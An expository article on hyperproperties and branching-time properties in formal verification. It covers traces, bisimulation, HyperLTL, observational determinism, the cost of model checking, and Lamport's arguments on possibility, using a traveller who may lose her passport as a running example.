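# Values that depend on more than one possible history: hyperproperties and branching-time properties

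## What is a trace, and when do two models of the world count as the same?

Hyperproperties and branching-time properties are two classes of condition that computer scientists use to describe systems with more than one possible future. Most conditions that engineers check concern one course of events at a time. For example, a lift must never move with its doors open, and anyone who watches it for a day can tell whether it kept to that rule that day. But some of what people value depends on more than one possible course of events. A password is safe only if an eavesdropper would have seen the same traffic had the password been different, and a recording of the actual traffic can't show whether that is true. A traveller has a way home if some route exists, even if she never takes it. A hyperproperty is a condition on the whole set of possible histories, while a branching-time property can also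 depend on where the histories divide. To apply either idea, we need to know what counts as a history and when one model of the world can stand in for another.

### Transition systems and traces

The usual model is a *transition system*. *Principles of Model Checking* (Baier and Katoen, 2008), a standard textbook, defines it as a set of states, some of which are starting states, together with a relation that fixes which states can follow which and a label for each state. A state is the complete condition of the system at one moment. For a traffic light, it might consist of the lamp's colour and the reading of a timer in the control box. A *label* records only the visible part of the state, here the colour. When more than one state can follow the current one, any of them may come next, and the model assigns them no probabilities.

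The choice of labels depends on what the modeller wants to know. Baier and Katoen give the example of a machine that takes a coin and then delivers either soda or beer. Someone who cares which drink comes out needs labels that name the drink. The labels "paid" and "drink" are enough for the rule that no drink comes without a coin, and the soda state and the beer state then have the same labels.

A run of the system is a sequence of states, each of which can follow the one before. The *trace* of that run is the sequence of its states' labels. For the traffic light, the trace is red, green, red, green and so on. The timer's reading is hidden state, so it is not part of the trace. Treating every trace as infinite is convenient, so for systems that halt, Baier and Katoen add a "stop" state that repeats forever.

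### Trace properties and trace equivalence

A *trace property* is a condition that each trace meets or fails by itself. Formally it is a set P of infinite label sequences, the ones that the condition allows, and a model M satisfies it when all the model's traces lie in that set:

Traces(M) ⊆ P

Suppose a model describes two traffic lights at a crossing. "The lights are never green together" is a trace property, and a single moment when both are green refutes it. "The first light is green infinitely often" is also a trace property, but no finite observation can refute it. If the lights switch in step, one turning red as the other turns green, the model satisfies both properties. If they switch independently, it satisfies neither, because each property fails on some possible trace.

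Two models are *trace equivalent* when they have the same set of traces. Baier and Katoen prove that this happens exactly when the models satisfy the same trace properties. If two models have the same traces, they satisfy the same trace properties, because whether a model satisfies a trace property depends only on its traces. For the converse, suppose that two models satisfy the same trace properties. The set of the first model's traces is a trace property, and the first model satisfies it. The second model must then satisfy it too, so every trace of the second is a trace of the first. The same argument with the models swapped shows that every trace of the first is a trace of the second, so the two sets are equal.

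Their everyday example is a second drinks machine with a selection button for each drink. When a customer inserts a coin, this machine blocks one of the buttons, and the model doesn't specify which. Both machines have the same possible sequences of payments, sodas and beers, so they are trace equivalent. But right after payment, the first machine can still deliver either drink, while the second can deliver only one.

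### Machines A and B

Two even smaller machines show the same gap, and they are a useful test case for any value about what is still possible. Machine A has two states, s and g. It starts in s, which is blank (its label is empty), and from there it can stay in s or move to g. State g is labelled p, and once the machine enters g it stays there forever. Machine B is Machine A with one more blank state, t, which the machine can enter from s but never leave.

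| State | Label | Next states in Machine A | Next states in Machine B |
|---|---|---|---|
| s (start) | blank | s, g | s, g, t |
| g | p | g | g |
| t | blank | (absent) | t |

One can read the machines as describing a woman abroad who sends a postcard every day. A blank card means that she is still away, and p means that she is home, where she then stays. In Machine A she can leave for home on any day. In Machine B she may also lose her passport one day and never get a replacement, which leaves her stuck abroad. Her cards are blank both before and after the loss.

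Now for the traces. A run of Machine A can stay in s for ever, and its trace is then blank for ever. Otherwise the run spends some number n of moments in s, at least one, and then moves to g, which gives n blanks followed by p for ever. Since nothing leads out of g, there are no other runs. Machine B can do all of this too. Its only additional runs spend one or more moments in s and the rest of time in t. Both s and t are blank, so the trace of such a run is blank for ever, and that trace is already on Machine A's list. Hence:

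Traces(A) = Traces(B) = { blank, blank, blank, … } together with { n blanks, then p, p, p, … : n ≥ 1 }

No trace property distinguishes the machines. In Machine A, though, an endless series of blank cards can only come from a woman who could have gone home on any day and never did, while in Machine B it can also come from a woman who could not have gone home.

### Bisimulation

Detecting that difference requires a stricter test of sameness, which compares the two models state by state. A *bisimulation* matches states of one model with states of the other. The starting states must match, and matched states must carry the same label. Whenever either of two matched states has a step to a new state, the other must have a step to a state that matches the new one. A state may match several states in the other model. Two models are bisimilar when a bisimulation exists between them.

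A traffic light's control box might record whether the current cycle is odd or even but never use that record. This light has two red states and two green ones. If we match both reds with the single red of an ordinary light, and both greens with its single green, every step either light can take has a counterpart in the other. The two lights are therefore bisimilar, and we can model the simpler one without losing anything.

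Bisimilar models are always trace equivalent. If one model can copy the other step by step, it can copy any whole sequence of steps, so each trace of either model is a trace of the other. Focardi and Gorrieri (2001) give this argument in *Classification of Security Properties* for a version of bisimulation that ignores internal steps. The converse is false, and Machines A and B are a counterexample. Suppose a bisimulation between them existed.

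1. It would have to match s in Machine A with s in Machine B, because both are starting states.
2. Machine B has a step from s to t. Machine A therefore needs a step from its own s to a state that matches t. Since t is blank and g shows p, the only candidate is the step from s back to s. So s in Machine A would have to match t.
3. Machine A has a step from s to g, which shows p. The state t would need a step to a state that shows p, and its only step leads back to t, which is blank.

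The matching breaks down there. Steps 1 and 2 left no alternative, so no cleverer matching exists.

The sentence "there is a next state that is blank and has no step to p" is true at the start of Machine B, where t is such a state, and false at the start of Machine A. Sentences like this, built from "there is a step to a state where …" with "and" and "not", make up a language called Hennessy–Milner logic. According to the Hennessy–Milner theorem, two states are bisimilar exactly when they satisfy the same sentences of that language, provided that each state has only finitely many next states under any one label. Girlando and Montesi (2026), in *Library-Grade Modal Logic*, include a version of the theorem in their library for the proof-checking language Lean. They apply the library to a famous pair of vending machines from the computer scientist Robin Milner. One machine accepts a coin and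 then offers tea or coffee. The other commits to one of the two drinks when it accepts the coin. Both machines allow the same sequences of coins and drinks, but they are not bisimilar, because after the coin the first is in a state from which both drinks are available, and the second has no such state.

In each of these pairs, the problem comes from a step whose visible part doesn't determine the next state. When Machine B shows another blank, it may be in s or t, whereas Machine A can only be in s. If neither model has this ambiguity, trace equivalence and bisimilarity coincide, a result that goes back to the computer scientist David Park.

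### From coarse to fine

*The Linear Time – Branching Time Spectrum* (van Glabbeek, 1990) orders eleven notions of equivalence by how many models each treats as the same, and a later, longer version has fifteen. Trace equivalence is the coarsest, and bisimulation is the finest that van Glabbeek could define purely by which steps lead where. He labels the steps ("insert coin"), while Baier and Katoen label the states, but the ordering rests on the same idea. He explains most of the notions by what an observer would have to be able to do. For trace equivalence, the observer only watches a display and writes down each action as it happens. In the middle of the range, she can also block some actions with switches and see when the machine stalls. For bisimulation, she must be able to copy the machine at any moment and run the copies under all possible conditions, and van Glabbeek notes the complaint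 that nobody can do this.

That complaint has force if an equivalence is meant to capture what an observer could find out, but much less if it is meant to capture what someone cares about. The woman in the story cares whether she can get home, and she would care just as much if no reader of her postcards could ever tell. Bisimulation is also too coarse for some concerns, because it ignores how many copies of an option there are and so counts two identical ferries home as one. Van Glabbeek mentions a finer notion, tree semantics, that counts them separately. A traveller who wants a spare ferry in case the first one sinks would need either tree semantics or a model that includes the sinking.

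### What a change of model can lose

The number of states in a realistic system easily exceeds what a computer's memory can hold, so engineers check a smaller model instead. Baier and Katoen ask that the smaller model preserve the truth or falsity of the properties in question, so one has to say which properties matter before one can say which models are interchangeable. Van Glabbeek similarly argues that process theory has no "true" standard of sameness to discover, because what matters in a system's behaviour depends on its surroundings and its user's interests.

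He points out that a coarse equivalence treats more models as interchangeable, so two systems may be provably equivalent under it but not under a finer one. But if the system is later used in an environment where more of its behaviour is observable, a proof that relied on the coarse notion may have to be redone from scratch. When a system's future use is uncertain, he therefore prefers the finest notion that is still convenient. He calls bisimulation a safe bet, since it is "hard to imagine ever running into an environment that distinguishes bisimilar processes".

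Anyone who holds values about the world and replaces one model of it with another faces the same choice about which differences between models to ignore. If one of her values depends on an ignored difference, it is lost because it can't be expressed in the new model, not because it was outweighed or misjudged. Someone who sorts models by their traces will treat the journeys with and without the passport trap as the same, even though only the journey without the trap is always recoverable, meaning that the traveller can get home from every state she can reach.

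A common way to write down what someone wants is a utility function on histories, which gives each history a number. If histories are traces, such a function scores one trace at a time. Suppose it gives 1 to every trace that reaches home and 0 to the trace that is blank forever. Machines A and B then each have traces that score 1 and a trace that scores 0. Whatever numbers the function assigns, the two machines get the same scores because they have the same traces. A function of this kind can express a wish to get home, but it is not obvious that it can express a wish to be able to get home, that a secret be safe, or that officials treat like cases alike, since each of these concerns what would or could have happened on some other course of events. The remaining question is which of these wishes we can express by looking at all the traces together, and which depend on the branching as well.

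## What is a hyperproperty, and what can it say that a trace property cannot?

*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) introduced hyperproperties, which are conditions on a system's whole set of traces, because many security policies, such as keeping a password secret, cannot be expressed as trace properties. *Whither Specifications as Programs* (Naumann and Ngo, 2019) explains the difference with the example of a book. A reader can check a book's spelling one sentence at a time, but cannot tell that way whether the book is suspenseful.

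### A set of sets

Clarkson and Schneider represent a system by its set of traces, T. As before, a trace property is a set P of allowed traces, and the system satisfies it when T ⊆ P. A hyperproperty H is a set of sets of traces. Each member of H is the complete trace set of one acceptable system, and a system satisfies H when its own trace set is among them:

T satisfies the hyperproperty H when T ∈ H

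Suppose a posted letter has only two possible histories, arriving and getting lost. There are then three kinds of postal service, because the letter can only arrive, can only get lost, or can do either. A condition on postal services picks out some, all or none of these three kinds, so there are eight possible conditions. Four of them are trace properties: "the letter always arrives", "the letter always gets lost", a trivial condition that every service meets, and an impossible one that none meets. The other four, "the letter may arrive", "the letter may get lost", "both outcomes are possible" and "the outcome is certain", are hyperproperties but not trace properties.

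Every trace property P has an equivalent hyperproperty, which Clarkson and Schneider call its *lift*. The lift is the set of all subsets of P (its power set). A system's traces all lie in P exactly when its trace set is one of those subsets, so the same systems satisfy P and its lift.

This gives a test for whether a condition is a trace property. If a lift accepts a system, it also accepts any system with only some of that system's traces. If it accepts several systems, it also accepts the system that merges all their traces. Conversely, any hyperproperty that behaves in both these ways is the lift of the set of all traces in the systems it accepts. To show that a condition is not a trace property, we can look for a system that stops meeting it when a trace is removed, as with "the letter may get lost", or for two systems that meet it separately but not when merged, as with "the outcome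 is certain".

Whether a system satisfies H depends only on T. Two trace-equivalent models have the same T, so they satisfy the same hyperproperties. No hyperproperty of the visible traces can therefore distinguish Machine A from Machine B, the one with the hidden trap. Trace properties can already distinguish any two models whose traces differ, so hyperproperties don't distinguish any additional pairs. They do allow more ways to divide systems into acceptable and unacceptable ones. For example, a hyperproperty can accept both the perfect postal service and the hopeless one while rejecting the service that sometimes loses a letter, but no single trace property can.

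### An average over all runs

Clarkson and Schneider count availability as part of security, and one of their examples is a promise about speed. Suppose a web service has three possible runs, each containing one request, with response times of 0.2, 0.4 and 1.8 seconds.

"The mean response time in each run is under one second" is a trace property. Each run has its own mean, and the service fails because of the third run. If the promise is instead "The mean response time over all runs is under one second", the service passes, since the mean is 2.4 / 3 = 0.8 seconds. But if the fastest run is removed, the mean of the remaining two is 2.2 / 2 = 1.1 seconds, and the service fails, because the slow run is acceptable only if there are enough fast ones. If this promise were a trace property, all three original traces would have to be allowed, and removing one could not make the service fail.

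Clarkson and Schneider define mean response time by pooling the response times from all possible runs into one set and taking the mean of that set. If the set is infinite, one must first define its mean, and some infinite sets have none. Clarkson and Schneider also describe a service that passes because its slow runs are rare, but a set of traces doesn't record how rare a run is. Naumann and Ngo suggest weighting the average by how likely the different requests are, which requires probabilities that an ordinary transition system lacks.

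### Observational determinism

The second example, *observational determinism*, concerns secrecy. Secret inputs are called *high*, and whatever an outside observer may see is called *low*. A system satisfies observational determinism if any two of its traces that look the same to the observer at the start look the same to her throughout. What she sees can then depend only on what she could see at the start, not on any secret.

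Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2014), in *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties*, give a one-line program that violates it:

l := h

The program copies the secret h into the public variable l. Suppose h is 0 or 1 and l starts at 0. If h is 0, the observer sees 0, 0, 0 and so on. If h is 1, the observer sees 0, 1, 1 and so on. Neither sequence shows a leak by itself, because a program that always displayed the same sequence would reveal nothing about h.

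No single trace can violate observational determinism. A system with only one trace always satisfies the condition, because that trace can only be compared with itself. A trace property that accepted all of these one-trace systems would have to allow every trace, so it would accept every system, including the program that copies the secret.

*The Complexity of Monitoring Hyperproperties* (Bonakdarpour and Finkbeiner, 2021) describes a leak of this kind that Bonakdarpour encountered as a user of EDAS, a website for managing academic conferences. In a table of submitted papers, two were from a conference that had announced its decisions. The "Session" column read "not yet assigned" for the accepted paper and was empty for the rejected one. Two papers at another conference were still officially pending, but the column read "not yet assigned" for one and was empty for the other. By comparing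 the rows, an author could work out both pending decisions before they were announced. Each row came from a separate execution of the software, and no single row revealed the decisions on its own. The paper treats the leak as a violation of noninterference, the wider family of conditions to which observational determinism belongs.

Observational determinism rejects a system that makes the result of a coin toss public, even if the system holds no secrets, because two runs with the same start can look different. Yet it accepts a program that counts h down to zero and never reads or writes l. Clarkson and colleagues point out that an adversary with a clock could learn h from the program's running time. Whether this counts as a leak depends on whether the low observations include running time.

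Checking what a process knows also requires comparing the actual run with other possible runs. Naumann and Ngo mention the requirement that a process in a computer network should know which process is the leader. In the technical sense, it knows this in a given run if every possible run that fits its observations has the same leader.

### Hypersafety and hyperliveness

The theory of trace properties classifies them by how they can fail. "The two traffic lights are never green together" is a *safety* property, because any trace that violates it has a finite beginning after which nothing can repair the violation. "The first light is green infinitely often" is a *liveness* property, because every finite beginning can continue into a trace that satisfies it.

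Clarkson and Schneider extend this division to hyperproperties by imagining an observer who watches a system from outside and can reset it at any time. At any moment she has collected a finite set of finite traces. She can let runs continue or start new ones, but she can't undo what she has seen. She also can't observe that a behaviour is impossible, since it might appear after the next reset.

A hyperproperty is *hypersafety* if every system that violates it can produce a finite set of finite traces that proves the violation, whatever is observed later. Observational determinism is an example. For the program that copies its secret, the two short traces "0, 0" and "0, 1" are enough to prove a violation, because neither longer runs nor additional ones will make that pair agree. Bonakdarpour notes that a monitor for hyperproperties must store the traces it has already evaluated to compare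 them with later ones, whereas a monitor for trace properties typically need not.

A hyperproperty is *hyperliveness* if any finite set of finite traces can still belong to a system that satisfies it. A limit on the mean response time over all runs is an example. An observer who has seen only responses of 0.4 and 1.8 seconds calculates a mean of 1.1, but she can't conclude that the service exceeds the limit, because a run of 0.2 seconds may also be possible and would lower the mean to 0.8. A limit on the longest response in any run would be an ordinary safety property, because a single response over the limit would violate it.

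Clarkson and Schneider prove that every hyperproperty H is the intersection of a hypersafety property S and a hyperliveness property L, and their proof constructs S and L.

1. Let S contain every system for which no finite observation rules out H. All members of H are in S. If a system is outside S, some observation of it rules out H, and that observation also puts every other system that could produce it outside S. So S is hypersafety.
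2. Let L contain all members of H together with all systems outside S. Take any finite observation. If it is compatible with H, some system in H extends it. If not, every system that extends it is outside S and therefore in L. So L is hyperliveness.
3. A system in both S and L is either in H or outside S. Since it is in S, it must be in H.

The requirements for a medical records system include both parts. The system must keep records confidential, which is a hypersafety requirement if confidentiality means observational determinism. It must also eventually notify patients whenever someone opens their records, which is a liveness requirement. The theorem shows that every hyperproperty splits this way, but it doesn't give a method for checking the parts.

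### Running k copies side by side

Checking is easiest when a fixed number of traces is enough to show any violation. A *k-safety* hyperproperty is a hypersafety property whose violations can each be shown with at most k traces. Ordinary safety properties correspond to k = 1, and observational determinism to k = 2.

Larger values of k arise when a system splits a secret into k shares, all of which are needed to reconstruct it. The policy is that the system must not output all k shares across its runs. Suppose each run outputs one share. An observer needs at least k runs to show a violation, because after k − 1 runs she is still missing at least one share, and the system might never output it.

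A limit on leakage works similarly. Clarkson and colleagues consider a deterministic program whose possible secrets are all equally likely, and measure leakage by how much one run helps an attacker who gets a single guess. The program leaks at most n bits if no 2ⁿ + 1 traces that start with the same low input all look different to the low observer. Showing that a program violates a three-bit limit therefore takes nine traces.

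The standard technique for such conditions is *self-composition*, which turns a comparison between runs into a check on single runs of a larger system. In the sequential version, the engineer places a second copy of the program after the first and renames its variables. For the leaky program this gives:

l := h; l′ := h′

She then checks an ordinary condition on the combined program: if l = l′ at the start, then l = l′ at the end, whatever the values of h and h′. If l and l′ both start at 0, with h = 0 and h′ = 1, the combined program ends with l = 0 and l′ = 1, so it fails the condition.

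In the parallel version, the copies move together, one step at a time. *A Temporal Logic of Security* (Koleini, Clarkson and Micinski, 2013) compares this to a zip, which turns the sequences 1, 2, 3 and 4, 5, 6 into the single sequence (1,4), (2,5), (3,6). Clarkson and Schneider prove that for every k-safety hyperproperty there is an ordinary safety property that the k-fold system satisfies exactly when the original system satisfies the hyperproperty. The safety property forbids every combined trace that begins with a zipped-up violation. Running a violating set of k traces from the original system side by side gives a forbidden combined trace, and unzipping a forbidden combined trace gives back the violation.

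Self-composition can greatly increase the number of states to check, from a thousand to a million with two copies and a billion with three. It also doesn't work for every hyperproperty. Clarkson and Schneider combine all the secret-sharing policies into one, which forbids the system from outputting all k shares of a secret split into k shares, for any k. The combined policy is still hypersafety, because any violation involves some particular k, but no fixed number of copies covers every k.

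Some members of the noninterference family pose a different difficulty because they have the form "for every run there is another run such that …". A system violates such a condition when some run has no matching run, which an observer can't see by comparing a few runs. Koleini and colleagues judged that self-composition did not seem able to express such conditions over infinite runs.

### Reading a HyperLTL formula

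To have a computer check a hyperproperty, one needs a formal language in which to write it. Linear temporal logic, or LTL, is a common language for trace properties, with symbols for "next", "until" and "always". It describes one trace at a time. Clarkson and colleagues extended it to *HyperLTL* by giving traces names, so that one formula can refer to several of them. Finkbeiner (2025), in *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*, a survey of the field, writes observational determinism as follows, with l for a low input and o for the output that the observer sees:

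∀π. ∀π′. (l_π ↔ l_π′) → G (o_π ↔ o_π′)

| Symbols | Read aloud |
|---|---|
| ∀π. | for every trace π of the system |
| ∀π′. | and every trace π′ of the system, |
| (l_π ↔ l_π′) | if l has the same value on π and π′ at the start, |
| → | then |
| G | at every moment |
| (o_π ↔ o_π′) | o has the same value on π and π′. |

A small change to a formula can change which systems satisfy it. Fortin, Kuijer and colleagues (2023), in *HyperLTL Satisfiability Is Highly Undecidable, HyperCTL\* is Even Harder*, give a version with a second G before the first bracket, which compares the inputs at every moment and not only at the start. A machine that repeats each public input back to its user fails Finkbeiner's formula, because two users who begin with the same input and later type different things will see different outputs. The machine satisfies the other version, which requires equal outputs only when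 all the inputs agree.

A HyperLTL formula may also use ∃, "there is a trace", but all its quantifiers come at the front and range over whole traces. The related logic HyperCTL\* can also introduce new paths partway through a trace. HyperLTL is also used outside security. For example, Finkbeiner uses it to require that an error-resistant code turn any two different messages into signals that differ in at least d places, so that noise is less likely to cause one to be mistaken for the other.

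HyperLTL can express only some hyperproperties. It can't express that a set of traces has a common deadline, a time by which a given event has happened on every trace. This is a hyperproperty because it depends only on the set of traces. Machine A's traces, without the one on which the traveller never goes home, have no common deadline for her return. She gets home on each of them, but for any date there is a trace on which she gets home later.

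### What checking costs

*Model checking* is the task of deciding whether a given system satisfies a given formula. For HyperLTL and systems with finitely many states, an algorithm can always do this, but the cost depends heavily on how often the formula switches between "for every trace" and "there is a trace". Finkbeiner's survey gives the following costs in terms of the size of the system, with the formula held fixed:

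| Switches between ∀ and ∃ | Memory needed as the system grows |
|---|---|
| none (for example observational determinism) | logarithmic, for a nondeterministic algorithm |
| one | polynomial |
| two | exponential |
| three | doubly exponential |

Each further switch adds another exponential because of how the basic algorithm works. It builds an automaton, a simple abstract machine that reads several traces at once and accepts the combinations that fit the formula. It then removes the quantifiers one at a time, starting from the innermost. Removing an ∃ takes relatively little computation. The algorithm treats "for every trace" as "there is no trace for which it fails", so at each switch it has to build an automaton that accepts exactly what the old one rejected, and the new automaton can be exponentially larger. No fixed number of exponentials is enough for all formulas. According to *Logics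 for Context-free Hyperproperties* (2026), the problem is complete for a class called Tower, named after the towers of exponents that bound the resources it needs, while for plain LTL polynomial memory suffices. For programs whose recursive calls can nest without limit, the problem is undecidable even with two ∃ quantifiers and no switch, meaning that no algorithm answers correctly in every case.

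These are worst cases, and the formulas people want to check are usually simple. Pacheco (2026) observes in *OmegaHyper* that most published test problems have at most one switch. The structure of the system can also make checking easier. Bonakdarpour shows that polynomial memory suffices for any number of switches if the system has no loops except in its final states, as in some security protocols that pass through a fixed sequence of phases.

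Even so, small programs can be hard to check. One of Pacheco's test programs, with three threads and a secret three-bit PIN, has 9,342 states when all are listed. Pacheco's tool OmegaHyper reduces them to 731, mainly by not listing separate states for values that never change, such as the PIN, or that the program chooses again at each step. The tool found a run that leaks the PIN because a counter passes through the PIN's value and the comparison between them affects a public result. On 120 test problems, it improved on earlier tools of its kind by up to several orders of magnitude. Tools that search only up to a fixed depth still handle larger systems when a short violation exists, but in general they can't show that a system has no violations.

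Before checking a system against a formula, one may want to know whether the formula is *satisfiable*, meaning that some set of traces meets it. *Deciding Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner and Hahn, 2016) showed that an algorithm can decide this for formulas without switches, and that the problem is no harder than for LTL. An algorithm can also decide whether one such formula implies another, so a designer can find out whether two secrecy requirements conflict or whether one makes the other redundant. The paper also showed that satisfiability is undecidable for formulas of the form "for every trace there is a trace". Roughly, each trace can describe one row of an infinite grid of tiles, and the formula can require every row to have a next one, so these formulas can encode tiling problems that no algorithm can solve. Fortin and colleagues proved that, for HyperLTL as a whole, no procedure can eventually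 confirm every satisfiable formula, even if it is allowed to run forever on the unsatisfiable ones.

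## Can a set of traces tell us whether options stay open?

A traveller abroad who asks whether she can get home may mean different things. We can tell from a set of traces whether she could get home when she set out, and whether someone who has read her postcards so far can rule out her return. But we can't tell from the traces alone whether she can still get home from whatever situation she ends up in, which is what it takes for the option to stay open.

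### Possible from the start

These questions have different formulas in *computation tree logic*, or CTL. A CTL formula describes a state, and each temporal operator is a pair of letters. The first letter, a *path quantifier*, is E for "on at least one path from here" or A for "on every path from here". The second is F for "at some moment" or G for "at every moment", including the present. So EF p holds in a state when at least one path from that state reaches p, and AF p holds when every path does. A model satisfies a formula when its starting state does.

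If a model has a single starting state, EF p is true exactly when at least one trace contains p. We can then call p *possible from the start*. This possibility is a hyperproperty because it depends only on the set of traces, and in HyperLTL it is ∃π. F p_π. It isn't a trace property, since it fails if we remove every trace that reaches home from Machine A.

Clarkson and Schneider consider the property that at least one of a program's runs terminates. They write it as "EF terminates" and classify it as hyperliveness, because however many unfinished runs an observer has collected, a run that terminates may still turn up. The nearest trace property is much stronger, since it requires every run to terminate.

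Their full version asks for a terminating run from every starting state, and the visible traces may not be enough to check this when there are several starting states. Suppose the traveller begins either in s or, having already lost her passport, in t. The traces are the same as Machine A's. We can tell from them that she can get home from at least one starting state, but not whether she can from both, because the two states look alike.

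An ordinary tool for trace properties can check the simple version. Hillel Wayne, a formal methods consultant, describes how in *Proving What's Possible* (2026), a post in the newsletter Computer Things. The user asks the tool to verify that p never happens, and any counterexample it finds is a route to p.

So reachability alone does not require a branching-time model. CTL has a formula for it and LTL does not, but this is a difference between the two languages. Emerson and Lei point out in *Modalities for Model Checking* that an LTL formula used as a specification usually carries an unwritten "for all possible futures". If we replace that with "for some possible future", the LTL formula F p is enough to express that p is reachable.

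### Always recoverable

The CTL formula AG EF p means that from every reachable state, some path leads to a state where p holds. When a model satisfies this formula, p is *always recoverable*. Machine A satisfies it, but Machine B, the one with the hidden trap, does not.

1. Machine A can only get into s and g. From s, one step leads to g, which shows p. In g, p already holds. So EF p holds in both states, and AG EF p holds at the start.
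2. Machine B can also get into t. The only step from t leads back to t, which is blank, so no path from t reaches p. EF p fails in t, and AG EF p therefore fails at the start.
3. The two machines have the same set of traces, T, so no condition on the set of visible traces can agree with AG EF p on both.

However, bisimilar models either all satisfy AG EF p or all fail to. Suppose M and N are bisimilar and p is always recoverable in M. For every state N can reach, M has a matching path to a matching state, and from there some path leads to a state where p holds. N has a path that matches this one from its original state, and that path also ends in a state where p holds. "Always recoverable" is therefore a branching-time property in the sense used here.

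"Always recoverable" doesn't require the traveller to go home. In Machine A she may stay abroad forever, so the machine violates the trace property "she eventually gets home".

### What an observer can rule out

An observer who knows the trace set T can check, as each postcard arrives, whether the cards so far are compatible with a return. The answer is always yes if T satisfies the *observer's possibility* condition: for every finite beginning w of a trace in T, some trace in T starts with w and shows p at the end of w or later.

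Both machines pass. Every beginning is either all blanks or blanks followed by one or more p's, and in each case T contains a continuation with p. Suppose the woman in Machine B has sent five blank cards and is in t. "Five blanks, then p for ever" is still in the trace set, because a run that stayed in s can produce it, so her reader can't yet rule out p. But she can't follow that continuation from t, because it belongs to a different run.

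If p is always recoverable, the observer's possibility also holds, because the run that produced a beginning has reached some state, and a path leads from that state to p. If the observer's possibility holds, p is possible from the start. Neither implication can be reversed. Machine B is a counterexample to the reverse of the first. We get a counterexample to the reverse of the second by changing Machine B so that the traveller's cards say "passport lost" once she is in t.

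| Condition | Machine A | Machine B | Machine B with the loss on the cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible from the start (EF p) | yes | yes | yes |
| Observer's possibility | yes | yes | no |
| Always recoverable (AG EF p) | yes | no | no |

For a machine with finitely many states, the observer's possibility holds exactly when *some* machine with the same traces is always recoverable. When one exists, it can be built by using the finite beginnings in T as states and letting each step add one label. The new machine produces the same traces as the original, and each continuation in the trace set is a path it can actually take. For Machine B, this construction gives a machine that is bisimilar to Machine A. A reader of postcards who infers that the traveller can get home is in effect assuming the most favourable machine that fits the evidence.

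The observer's possibility is closely related to *relative liveness*. Ultes-Nitsche and Wolper, in *Checking Properties within Fairness and Behavior Abstractions*, call P a relative liveness property of a system when every finite beginning of the system's behaviour has some continuation, within that behaviour, that satisfies P. In a finite-state machine, the observer's possibility of p is the relative liveness of "p happens infinitely often". Whatever has happened, the observer can find a continuation that reaches p, treat the result as a new beginning, and repeat. (Relative liveness of "p happens at some moment" would be weaker, because a single p in the past would satisfy it for good.)

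Ultes-Nitsche and Wolper give an example from computing with the same structure as Machines A and B. A server answers requests with a result if its resource is free and with a rejection if the resource is locked. In the correct version, the server can free a locked resource. In a faulty version, a lock is permanent. When all actions are visible, "results come infinitely often" is a relative liveness property of the correct server only. If an engineer hides everything except requests, results and rejections, both servers reduce to the same small diagram, which no longer shows the permanent lock, and "results come infinitely often" is a relative liveness property of that diagram.

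### "Sometime" and "not never"

The argument about which kind of possibility programmers need began with a confusion over words. Leslie Lamport, who later received the Turing Award for work on concurrent and distributed systems, attended a Stanford seminar around 1978 on the temporal logic that Amir Pnueli had recently introduced to computer science. Lamport recalls in a note on *"Sometime" Is Sometimes "Not Never"* that people got confused because "always" and "eventually" had their everyday meanings in Pnueli's logic, where, for example, if it doesn't always rain, it eventually stops.

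Lamport (1980), in *"Sometime" Is Sometimes "Not Never"*, traced the problem to two views of time. In linear time, only one future will occur, so if p isn't never true, it must be true sometime. Branching time considers all possible futures, so "sometime p" means that p happens in every future (AF p), while "not never p" means that it happens in at least one (EF p).

Lamport recommended branching time for reasoning about nondeterministic algorithms, where theorists imagine a machine that tries every alternative at once and succeeds if one of them does. A concurrent program, in which several processes run side by side, also has many possible orders of events, but only one of them will occur. For these programs he preferred linear time, partly because programmers often reason that p either happens eventually or stays false forever, which is a valid inference in linear time but not in his branching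 logic.

He also proved that neither logic can express everything the other can. "From some moment on, p holds for ever" has no equivalent in his branching logic, and he needed such conditions to state that a process which is ready again and again eventually gets its turn. Conversely, "not never p" has no equivalent in his linear logic. To prove this, he compared two models. In the smaller one, an execution that starts in a state q, where p is false, stays in q for ever. The larger model adds one execution, which leads from q to a state where p is true. Any linear-time assertion that holds on every execution of the larger model also holds on every execution of the smaller one, but "not never p" is true only of the larger.

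The two models in this theorem have different sets of executions, so the theorem doesn't prove that reachability needs branching. It shows that "not never p" isn't a trace property, but a hyperproperty can still distinguish the models. Proving that a condition needs branching requires two models with the same traces, one that satisfies the condition and one that doesn't. Machines A and B are such a pair for AG EF p, but no such pair exists for EF p with a single starting state.

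*"Sometimes" and "Not Never" Revisited*, Emerson and Halpern's reply to Lamport, defined CTL\*, a logic in which E or A can stand before any linear-time assertion. CTL\* can express both of Lamport's examples. Lamport had anticipated a combined system and saw little value in it. He thought a more expressive logic isn't automatically better, since a temporal logic is meant to hide irrelevant details.

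Eighteen years later he published a way to prove possibility while staying in linear time. Lamport (1998), in *Proving Possibility Properties*, calls P "always possible" when any execution, stopped at any point, has a continuation that makes P true. The definition has the same form as the observer's possibility. But his behaviours list the values of all the variables, so a history fixes the state, and the condition amounts to AG EF P. No single linear-time formula expresses it for all systems. For a given system, one can prove it as follows:

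1. Choose a rule for picking steps that leads towards P.
2. Show that the system can adopt the rule after any finite history, so that the rule excludes no history.
3. Show that P keeps happening if the system follows the rule from some point on.

In Lamport's example, x and y start at 0. Each step changes x by one, up or down, or changes y by one if x is 0. To prove that y = 17 is always possible, he gives a rule that reaches it from anywhere: "move x towards 0, and once it is there, move y towards 17". He also proves that the method is complete, meaning that some rule works whenever P is always possible, provided that one can express and prove the necessary facts about single steps. For Machine A the rule is to go home at the next step. Machine B has no such rule, because it cannot get home once it is in t.

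If we apply Lamport's definition to visible behaviours, hiding a variable can make a difference to a possibility property that doesn't mention it, contrary to what he says in the paper. Machine B is a counterexample if the hidden variable is the one that distinguishes s from t. While that variable is visible, a history that ends in t has no continuation to p, so p isn't always possible. After we hide it, only the traces are left, and every finite run of blanks has a continuation to p. Hiding a variable can't remove this kind of possibility, but it can make a system appear to have it.

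### Is possibility worth requiring?

Lamport developed this method although he doubts that anyone should require possibility of a system. In *Proving Possibility Properties*, he argues that nobody is interested in whether a system might produce the right answer. People want it never to produce a wrong answer and eventually to produce some answer, and both of these are trace properties. For example, they want a cash machine to give customers their money when they press the right buttons. Requiring only that a withdrawal be possible is too weak, because even someone without an account could get money if a meteorite hit the machine. Lamport (2025) adds in *A Science of Concurrent Programs* that knowing something might happen is of almost no practical use without some idea of its probability.

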